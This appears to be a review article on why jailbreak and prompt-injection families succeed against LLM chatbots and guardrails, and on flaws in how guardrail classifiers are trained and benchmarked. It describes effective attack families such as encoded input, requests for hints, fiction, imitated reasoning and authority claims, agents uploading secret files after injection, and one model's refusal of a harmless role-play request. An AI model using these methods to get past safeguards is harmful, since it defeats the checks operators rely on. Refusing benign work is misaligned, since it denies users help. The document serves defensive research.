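| The filter understands less than the model | Filters and checkers | Disguised messages do well if the model can read them | Only in part |
| Hints and altered versions fall outside the rule | System prompt, output filter, checker | Requests for clues do well until the rule covers them | Yes, but without an attacker |
| Helpfulness competes with secrecy | The model's training | Messages that press the model to comply do well | Yes, but for harmful requests |
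| The model mistakes material for instructions | The model's training and role markers | The same technique does well in one task and badly in another | Yes |
| Training has already covered famous attacks | The model's training, trained filters | Old attacks fail while new ones succeed | No |
| The ranking reflects the test | None in particular | The order changes with the judge, the number of tries or the defence | Yes |

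In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried about 30 jailbreaks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3 and proposed two early explanations for why jailbreaks succeed. "Competing objectives" means that a model's training to be useful conflicts with its training to be safe. "Mismatched generalization" means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training never covered. They were trying to elicit harmful content, not secrets, so their results apply to guarded chatbots only if the same mechanisms cause leaks.

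### Filters that understand less than the model

A simple filter checks the form of a message rather than its meaning, so it can let through a disguised message that the model can still interpret. One practical reason for this gap, according to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), is that filters have to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model can reason at length.

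Disguising a request should help an attack only if the model can decode it. When Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests in encoded form, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and GPT-3.5 to 3%. But 91% of GPT-3.5's replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't decode the request, so its lower rate doesn't make it safer in any useful sense. Wei and colleagues conclude that guardrails need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. However, the two models differ in many ways besides decoding ability, and the guardrail here was the models' own training rather than a filter.

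Wang gives the same explanation for why disguised input ranked first in *AttackEval*, although no model had to understand the messages in that test.

A checker as capable as the chatbot's model may still miss attacks that fool the chatbot. Gandalf's checker ran on the same model as the chatbot and tended to fail against the same attacks. Pfister and colleagues also noticed that the examples in the checker's instructions helped when an attack closely resembled one of them, but did little against unfamiliar attacks.

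A defence can stop a disguised message without understanding it, for example by letting through only approved subjects. Disguised messages succeeded much less often against Gandalf's topic chatbot than against the general one. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the model didn't recognise disguised text as being about wizards, but one of that chatbot's filters also rejected any message that didn't mention wizards. We can't tell from the trial whether the filter or the model made the difference.

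Filters also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that for some policies no guardrail can be perfect, even one that is itself a language model. These results rule out a guarantee of perfect filtering, but they don't predict how often a real filter will fail or which attack family will succeed most often. The second paper states that it sets no minimum for the average error and that a guardrail can still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

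### Rules that leave out hints

Requests for partial information, indirect requests and fiction did well against two of Gandalf's three chatbots, perhaps because they can draw out clues to a password without making the chatbot state it. If a developer tells a chatbot not to reveal a password and a user asks for a clue, the model may treat the clue as permitted. An output filter that searches for the exact word will also let the clue through, and a checker that must answer yes or no may answer that the password hasn't been revealed. Pfister and colleagues favour this explanation, but the ranking of attack families alone doesn't test it.

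If the explanation is right, a broader rule should help. Gandalf's long system prompt explicitly forbids clues, synonyms and translations, and it usually stopped more attackers than the one-sentence version. However, it also includes a fixed refusal and examples of requests to accept and reject, so any of these additions could have made the difference. Sahu and colleagues more than halved leaks under the same attacks by replacing a short instruction with explicit rules, but those rules were also longer and more detailed.

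Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, varied the secrecy instruction more carefully. They gave seven models a secret word and asked for a short story on any subject. The instruction told the models not to write the word or hint at it, and they never wrote it. But a second copy of the model, given up to 20 guesses after reading each story, named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials. When Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid every theme and image connected with the word, the number fell to 2.

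The wider rule made the word much harder to guess but didn't remove every trace of it. In another test, the reader saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret word, so random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy reached 79% for one model's stories under the original rule. Under the wider rule, it fell well below 50% for six of the seven models, because the writers avoided the word so strongly that the reader picked the other story. Someone who knew this could use the avoidance as a clue to the secret.

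These results support only part of the explanation. The models followed the narrow ban on writing the word but broke the wider ban on hinting, although both were in the instruction. A developer therefore can't prevent hints simply by mentioning them in the instruction. The results may also help explain why fiction attacks succeed, since stories leave a model many choices that the secret can influence. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because the models kept telling the same few jokes. But nobody was attacking the models, and a hint that slips into a story is different from one given on request.

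Longer rules can also increase leakage. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found that one model's ordinary answers contained stronger traces of a protected number under a detailed secrecy policy than under a one-line instruction.

### Helpfulness against secrecy

Developers first train a model to continue text, then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues argue that an attack can make these objectives conflict by including a harmless-looking instruction that the model cannot follow if it refuses. They attribute the conflict to the training method. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, which they describe as the basis for GPT-4's, rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Even safety training therefore balances safety against that original behaviour, and they doubt that making the model larger will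 remove the trade-off.

The researchers tested the idea by changing the part of an attack meant to create the conflict. One attack dictated an agreeable opening for GPT-4's reply and succeeded on 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the opening was neutral. A second attack restricted the wording of the reply to make a normal refusal difficult to write. It succeeded on 8 requests, and on none when they reversed the restrictions.

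Chance could easily explain the difference between 7 and 2, but probably not the one between 8 and 0. The second comparison shows that the content of the instruction matters, not just the presence of extra text. It doesn't show that competing training goals are the reason, because Wei and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-4 with different goals. They describe their evidence as indirect.

When the protected data is a password made of an ordinary word, revealing it isn't harmful in itself. The chatbot therefore has to weigh the user's request against the developer's instruction with less help from safety training than it has with harmful requests. If Alizadeh and colleagues are right that training has made models especially careful with passwords, how well a model keeps a secret depends partly on whether it was trained to treat that kind of data as sensitive.

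More recent evidence on persuasion fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others. In *LongPIBench*, a claim of authority made GPT-4o far more likely to approve code changes. The model may have responded to pressure to comply, or it may have misidentified who was giving the order. *It's a TRAP!* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, sorted successful injections by the principle of human persuasion they used. Appeals to what other people do made up 18.1% of the successes, and appeals to a shared identity 10.4%. These are shares of successes, not success rates. The distribution also varied between models, which suggests that no form of persuasion works equally well on all of them.

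Wang also attributes the success of flattery and distress attacks in *AttackEval* to training that rewards helpfulness. This is only an interpretation, because the test included no trained model.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both of Wei and colleagues' causes, but its experiment concerns mismatched generalization.

### Material mistaken for instructions

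A summariser should treat a document as material to process, but it may obey a command the document contains. This mistake involves the role markers around the text and the training that teaches a model to respect them. It would explain why messages telling the model to disregard its instructions worked better against Gandalf's summariser than against the general chatbot. Random assignment of chatbots makes this contrast fairly strong evidence, but the two chatbots also had different instructions and examples.

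Ye and colleagues provide the most direct test of the mechanism. They built an attack that imitates the style in which a model reasons to itself, then had another model rephrase each text, which kept the argument but removed that style. The attack's success rate in obtaining harmful content fell from 61% to 10%. The average probability that one model represented the planted text as its own reasoning, measured from its internal activity, also fell, from 79% to 29%.

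Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%, so the quality of the argument made little difference, as one would expect if the model followed the text because of its apparent source. Rephrasing may have changed something besides style, such as clarity, but that is a less convincing explanation for such a large drop when even absurd arguments worked.

Ye and colleagues also tested leaks by having an agent summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets. An attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file. Ordinary injections worked 0–2% of the time on all but one model, while those with imitated reasoning worked 56–70% of the time. In a further 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Success rose from 2% in the group where the command looked to the model least like a user's message to 70% in the group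 where it looked most like one. The surrounding texts differed in other ways, but the relationship also held among texts explicitly presented as coming from the user.

Two other studies fit this account. In the banking test by Alizadeh and colleagues, the message posing as the user succeeded 4.1% more often with the correct names and slightly less often with wrong ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* ranked imitating the model's reasoning first overall among the contest's strategies and found every model family susceptible to it.

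*INFUSE* (2026) describes a related mistake. GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions as if they were necessary steps in the user's task, and it still completed the task in 94.3% of attacked runs. This description is based on records of the agent's actions, not an experiment. The same behavior could equally suggest that models are too eager to help, because the agent tried to satisfy both the user and the attacker.

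The type of task doesn't always matter much. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 injection attempts across six kinds of industrial document work. Attempts to extract data succeeded 61–71% of the time, whatever the task, and the attacker's goal seemed to matter more than the field of work. This is evidence against the strong claim that every change of task changes the result. But all six tasks involved processing documents, so the study didn't compare text that a model should obey with text that it should only process.

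### Attacks that training has already covered

Telling a model to disregard its instructions is one of the oldest attacks. It may rank low today only because developers have trained models to resist it. If so, new attacks should succeed more often than well-known ones, and training a model against one family should do little to protect it from others.

Claude v1.3 appears to have been an early example. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed against it. The best of these attacks succeeded on 75% of the same requests to GPT-4. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same format, which suggests it reacted to the format rather than to any danger. Yet at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. A ranking based on Claude alone would have put role play last and given a false impression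 of the model's overall safety.

In *BrowseSafe++*, injections from a fixed collection succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of 1,024 web tasks, depending on the model. An attacker that could revise the injections and try up to 64 times per task succeeded on 30.66–95.41%. Part of this increase could come from repetition. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Without revision, 64 independent tries at an average success rate of 0.49% would succeed on at most 27% of tasks, or about 52% if the true starting rate were at the top of its 95% interval, so revision must have helped. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could explain the whole rise from 2.05% to 30.66%.

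Even where revising an attack helped, the new text may have worked because it suited the task better, not because training had covered the old text. Ye and colleagues argue more broadly that models resist injections by memorising known patterns, so developers have to anticipate each new attack. Their experiments show that models misjudge the source of text, which makes memorisation a plausible explanation for why older attacks fail, but they didn't examine the models' training data.

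Other work also suggests that safe behaviour doesn't spread easily beyond the cases used in training. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as well as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but had considerably more difficulty carrying the safe behaviour over to new tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of safeguards that fail in a language uncommon in the training data. Neither source explains why a particular attack family ranks where it does.

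A direct test would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included one family of attacks, then measure how often each family succeeds against both. None of these studies does that. Past training also can't explain the whole pattern in Gandalf, because the same three models ran both the general chatbot and the summariser, yet messages telling them to disregard their instructions worked better in one task than in the other.

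### Rankings that reflect the test

All five explanations apply only if the ranking reflects differences between the attacks themselves. It may instead depend on how many tries each attack gets, which defence it faces and how a judge scores the replies. Researchers can test this easily because they can change the procedure without retraining a model.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests. Attacks in uncommon languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when a program counted every reply without a standard refusal as a success. When another model graded the replies by stricter criteria, their success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

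The researchers read one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. The models in this test had often misunderstood the task, but someone looking only at the first ranking might have concluded that safety training fails in uncommon languages. This shows how a scoring rule can create misleading evidence for that concern, though the concern itself may still be correct.

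The number of tries can also change which attack succeeds more often. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat an attack based on fiction by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both to five replies per request, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. They had also reduced the number of separate searches by the rewording attack, so they can't attribute the reversal to the reply limit alone.

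An attack family can appear to succeed because of its technique when much of its success comes from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. In an earlier study with about as many tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the judges weren't identical and several of the requests were hardly harmful.

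The ranking of attacks also depends on the defence, which is why role assignment fell from second place to last in *AttackEval*. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared nine attacks with and without taking the defence into account. On one model, accounting for the defence moved a role-play attack up from ninth place to seventh. An attack that dictates the start of the reply fell from seventh to ninth on that model but stayed fourth on another.

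How an attack reaches the model can matter more than its wording. In *It's a TRAP!*, injections placed in buttons succeeded more than three times as often as those in links. If researchers put one family mostly in buttons and another mostly in links, they could mistake the effect of placement for an effect of technique.

Differences in testing can't explain everything, though. When Ye and colleagues removed the reasoning style from their attack but kept the requests and target models the same, its success rate fell by about 50 percentage points. That result identifies a cause for one attack, but most rankings compare whole families that differ in wording, length and many other ways at once.

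## What the rankings show about how guardrails are trained and tested

Many input filters are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell attacks from harmless messages. An attack family may do badly against such a filter simply because the developers collected many examples of it. A test may not reveal this dependence if its attacks come from the same collection as the training examples.

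### How developers build a classifier

The developer starts by collecting messages and labelling each one as an attack or as harmless. *PromptShield* (2025) describes one such collection. Its harmless messages come from public sets of chatbot conversations and instructions. Some of its attacks were made by adding hostile instructions to ordinary requests, following published techniques, and others are attacks that people have used in practice.

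The developer then divides the collection into three splits. Training on the first, the training split, adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until attacks tend to get high scores and harmless messages low ones. The developer uses the validation split to decide when to stop training and where to set the blocking threshold, the score at which the filter starts to block messages. The developer uses the test split only at the end, to produce the published results.

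### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Test results show how a classifier handles new attacks only if the test attacks are new to it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. It combines an input filter, labels that mark the source of each piece of text for the model, and a check on the reply.

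To train and test it, they took 612 attacks from public benchmarks and wrote 188 more. GPT-4o paraphrased each attack twice, and 1,440 paraphrases remained after a manual review. With 2,240 harmless questions, the dataset has 5,080 items, which the researchers split 80/10/10 within each attack category. (The sources they list add up to 2,240 attacks, but their table has 2,840, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

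The paper mentions no step to keep an attack and its paraphrases in the same split. If the researchers assigned the items at random, each other version of a test attack had an 80% chance of ending up in the training split. For a test attack with two other versions, the chance that the classifier trained on at least one of them is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

All five attack categories also appear in every split, so the test doesn't measure how the defence handles an unfamiliar kind of attack. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. Even under these favourable conditions, the most common reason attacks succeeded was new phrasing that the input filter failed to recognise (12 of 32 cases).

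Researchers can avoid the problem by putting all versions of an attack in the same split. They should do the same with data from public games, where players often repeat attacks. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts in the Gandalf trial, of which 246,401 were distinct, so about 12% were exact repeats. Players of Tensor Trust often reused attacks that had worked against them. Deleting exact repeats is not enough, because reworded copies remain.

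### Holding out families and collections

A stricter test than a random split leaves an entire attack family out of the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) compared the two on 5,441 prompts built from templates. With a random split, the classifier got every test prompt right, but about 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld disguised input, split messages and attacks in other languages from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66% for calling every prompt an attack.

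In a repeat of the experiment, every attack the classifier missed came from a family withheld from training. Neither more training data from the other families nor a larger model helped. But adding 24 examples of disguised input and split messages raised accuracy on a test of those two families from 66.7% to 96.5%.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out whole collections instead. The classifiers read a language model's internal activity and were trained on 18 public collections of attacks and harmless messages. Fomin measured them by AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message. On one Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 with the usual kind of split, but 0.912 when Fomin tested each collection with a classifier that had never trained on it. The share of pairs in which the harmless message outscored the attack therefore rose from 0.4% to about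 9%. On three other models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

One collection consists of attempts to extract a password, including some from Gandalf. The classifier detected 99.5% of them when it had trained on other attempts from the collection and 79.4% when it hadn't, although the two figures come from samples of different sizes. Every attempt came with the same system prompt and password, so a classifier that had trained on the collection could flag these messages by recognising the system prompt, without learning anything about how people extract passwords.

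Other results support this explanation. Using the same internal activity, a separate classifier correctly identified which collection a message came from 89% of the time. Most of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless messages, so recognising the collection is often enough to classify a message correctly as an attack or harmless.

Fomin also held out broad categories of attack. Accuracy on indirect injections was 62.3% when only the collection being tested was missing from training and 61.6% when all indirect injections were missing, so training on other collections of indirect injections barely helped. Accuracy also varied widely within the category, from 63% on one collection to 99% on another. Training on some examples from a broad category may do little to help a classifier detect the rest. Akhi's 24 examples probably helped so much because they came from the same narrow,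 template-based families as the test attacks.

There is at least one exception. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that the AdvGuard detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false positives. But each "family" in that test is the output of one published attack method or study, and all four aim to steal the system prompt, so they may have more in common than, say, flattery and disguised input. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the detector may produce false positives with other users.

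### Many attacks, few strategies

Developers also train the chatbot's model itself to resist injection, often by having a program attack the model and then training the model on the attacks that work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a stronger defence. Agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack in three of four tests, according to Zorz's November summary for Help Net Security, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

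The researchers ran two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They then trained separate copies of the model on each program's attacks. They trained some copies to imitate how the model behaved when it wasn't under attack, and others by reinforcement, with a reward for completing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's.

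For the final test, the researchers used 40 tasks from a different benchmark and three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The table gives each agent's result against whichever of the three attacks worked best, and the number of ordinary tasks it completed when not under attack. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model and training method | Hijacked, of 40: trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked, of 40: trained on PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks done, of 97: RL-Hammer | Ordinary tasks done, of 97: PISmith |
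|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

Only the difference in the top row is large. The other differences are one or two tasks, and on Llama the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. As Zorz explains, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Both collections therefore made that model harder to hijack, but the larger one helped less. The news summary could give the mistaken impression that training on attacks does harm.

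He and his colleagues think repetition is part of the reason. Once an attack program finds a strategy that works, it tends to reuse it on other tasks. Both programs encourage variety by measuring differences in wording, so a program can meet this requirement by rewording the same attack.

To check this, the researchers had a language model identify the strategies in each collection and rate how well they explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own program, which earns a reward for finding new strategies, reached about 0.6. This supports their explanation, but the unseen attacks all came from one published method, so the ratings may not hold for other attacks. The programs also differ in other ways besides how often they repeat themselves. A more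 direct test would be to train one copy of a model on a full collection and another on the same collection without the reworded repeats.

After the researchers trained agents with their full method, attackers who could revise their attacks about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The method uses more varied attacks but also changes how the agent learns, so the variety may not fully explain the result.

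The last two columns of the table show a drop in ordinary task completion that attack success rates don't measure. Llama completed 39 of the 97 ordinary tasks before training and 15 or 16 after imitation training. Its low hijacking rate may be partly because it now completes few tasks of any kind, as in the banking test by Alizadeh and colleagues.

### Why Gandalf's checker was weak

A developer can also teach a checker by putting examples in its instructions. Pfister and colleagues say Gandalf's checker was weak partly because such examples helped little against unfamiliar attacks, and partly because it used the same model as the chatbot.

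The general chatbot's checker had three examples, each with a reply that contained the whole password in disguised form. None involved a clue, a partial answer or a story, yet requests for partial information and fiction were among the most successful attack families against that chatbot. The ranking combines several levels, so it doesn't prove that better examples would have stopped those attacks. Pfister and colleagues didn't test a checker with a different model or different examples, which would have helped separate their two reasons. They also put more work into the long system prompt than into the checker, and they warn against using their results to rank types of defence in general.

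Small changes to a checker's instructions can greatly change how many attacks it catches and how many harmless messages it flags. Fomin tried four versions with a small Llama model. Given a plain question, the model caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless messages. Adding three examples raised these figures to 46% and 3.5%. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% but flagged 18.9% of harmless messages, including nine out of ten harmless emails in one collection. In the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a checker was the hardest single defence to beat. Gandalf's result comes from one checker with one set of instructions, so it may not hold for others.

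### The cost to ordinary users

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail blocks. Pfister and colleagues measured it for the general chatbot with the same 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones (legitimate requests that resemble attacks) that they had used to look for accidental leaks. They left out any prompt that the chatbot refused even without a guardrail. Each cell gives the rate for ordinary prompts, then for borderline ones.

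| Model | B: short prompt | C1: word filter | C2: checker | C3: long prompt | D: all combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2% / 6% | 8.7% / 28% | 6.5% / 14% | 5.6% / 20% | 11.0% / 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% / 0% | 2.4% / 24% | 0.3% / 2% | 0.1% / 12% | 2.2% / 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% / 2% | 3.4% / 26% | 0.5% / 4% | 0.2% / 4% | 1.9% / 26% |

Those rates are rough because there were so few borderline prompts. The 42%, for example, has a 95% interval from 28% to 57%. The word filter still looks like a poor tradeoff. With GPT-4, it blocked 26% of borderline prompts and stopped 43% of attackers, while the long prompt blocked 4% and stopped 93%. But these rates count only refusals, and the long prompt also made the chatbot's other answers noticeably shorter, which could be a drawback for users.

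False positives add up over a conversation. Pfister and colleagues considered ending a session after three blocked messages, which in their analysis stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all the individual guardrails. If an innocent user sends ten messages to the GPT-4o-mini chatbot at level D, and each has an independent 2.2% chance of being blocked, the user has about a 0.1% chance of losing the session. If all ten are borderline, as they might be on a technical support site, the chance is about 67%.

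Classifiers can also learn to treat words such as "ignore" as a sign of an attack, because these words are common in the attacks they train on. Researchers call the resulting false positives over-defence. Biswas describes a public test set, NotInject, with 339 harmless prompts that contain such words. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) pairs these prompts with attacks in one test and uses more ordinary harmless messages in another. Reporting both results shows how much of the false positive rate comes from deliberately difficult prompts.

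Adding harmless prompts with suspicious words to the training data can reduce this problem, but other features can mislead a classifier in the same way. Akhi's classifier allowed all 20 harmless test prompts that contained attack vocabulary. After Akhi added the 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data, which contained no harmless disguised prompts, the classifier treated the format itself as a sign of an attack. In a test with new formats, the share of harmless disguised prompts it allowed fell from 92% to 9%. If Akhi had tested only attacks, the 24 examples would have looked like a complete success.

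A detector's false positive rate depends on which harmless messages the researchers use. A detector from Deepset passed all 56 harmless prompts in the company's own test set but flagged 332 of the 418 in Akhi's, or 79%. Fomin found that a Deepset detector flagged 82% of harmless messages from other collections. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), detectors trained on one collection of documents flagged harmless documents from another. Training them on data with a smaller share of attacks reduced the false positives but let more attacks through.

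Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.8% for their full defence, measured on customer-support questions from a public dataset. That is lower than the 5.1% for the input filter alone, which is puzzling because any layer can block a question, so adding layers should never reduce the number blocked. They suggest as an explanation that one layer removes attacks before the next layer sees them, but the rate is based only on harmless questions.

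### Moving the threshold

A developer can make a filter look better against every family of attack without improving the classifier. Suppose a filter scores 50 messages that tell the model to disregard its instructions, 50 disguised attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, and the developer tries three thresholds:

| Blocking threshold | "Disregard" attacks that get past | Disguised attacks that get past | Harmless messages blocked |
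|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| 0.5 | 5 (10%) | 15 (30%) | 30 (3%) |
| 0.1 | 1 (2%) | 4 (8%) | 150 (15%) |

Lowering the threshold can't raise bypass rates or reduce the false positive rate, because the guardrail still blocks everything it blocked before, plus any messages with scores between the old threshold and the new one. If this service receives 10,000 harmless messages and 10 attacks a day, five from each family, the highest threshold stops about six attacks and blocks 50 harmless messages. The lowest stops nine or ten attacks and blocks 1,500 harmless messages.

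At a threshold of zero, the filter blocks every prompt, including all attacks. Some common metrics still give it a high score. Akhi reports F1, which combines the share of attacks that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Because two thirds of the test prompts were attacks, labeling every prompt an attack scored 79.5%, compared with 77.9% for the trained classifier.

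Comparing filters at the same false positive rate is fairer. When Fomin did this at about 3.5%, the classifier caught 68% of indirect injections and the checker with three examples caught 46%. But a threshold that gives the desired rate on one collection may give a different rate on another. The three detectors that Biswas had set to a 1% false positive rate on one collection missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the test data.

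A slightly lower threshold would have caught few of those missed attacks. The detectors gave them an average attack probability of 1% or less, no higher than many harmless messages received. To catch them without blocking a large share of legitimate users, a developer would need a classifier that scores these attacks higher than harmless messages.

### What a ranking can tell a developer

The same attack families can rank in opposite orders against two different detectors. Akhi tested the new classifier and a detector from ProtectAI on the same prompts. Both started from the same pretrained model, so they differed mainly in their training data. The table gives the share of attacks that got past each detector before Akhi added the 24 examples.

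| Attack family | Number of attacks | ProtectAI | Akhi's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised input | 300 | 0% | 82% |
| Split message | 180 | 1% | 12% |
| Hostile instruction inside a document | 190 | 21% | 0% |
| Hostile instruction after a document | 133 | 20% | 0% |

Disguised input is by far the most successful attack family against Akhi's classifier and the least successful against ProtectAI's, so neither ranking shows which family is strongest in general. Both rankings also measure only whether attacks bypass the classifier, not whether they make a chatbot leak protected data.

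Each column is still useful to the developer of that detector. Akhi's classifier had never trained on disguised or split attacks, and its column shows the gap clearly. ProtectAI's developers would learn to look at instructions placed in or after documents. A developer who finds such a gap should add varied attacks from that family and harmless messages in the same form to the training data, then test with attacks and harmless messages from other sources.

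Developers then have to measure the ranking again, because the repair can change it. After Akhi added the 24 examples, the classifier caught 96% of disguised attacks in formats it hadn't trained on, up from 23%. A developer who still relied on the old ranking would work on a gap that had mostly closed and miss the new problem with harmless disguised messages.
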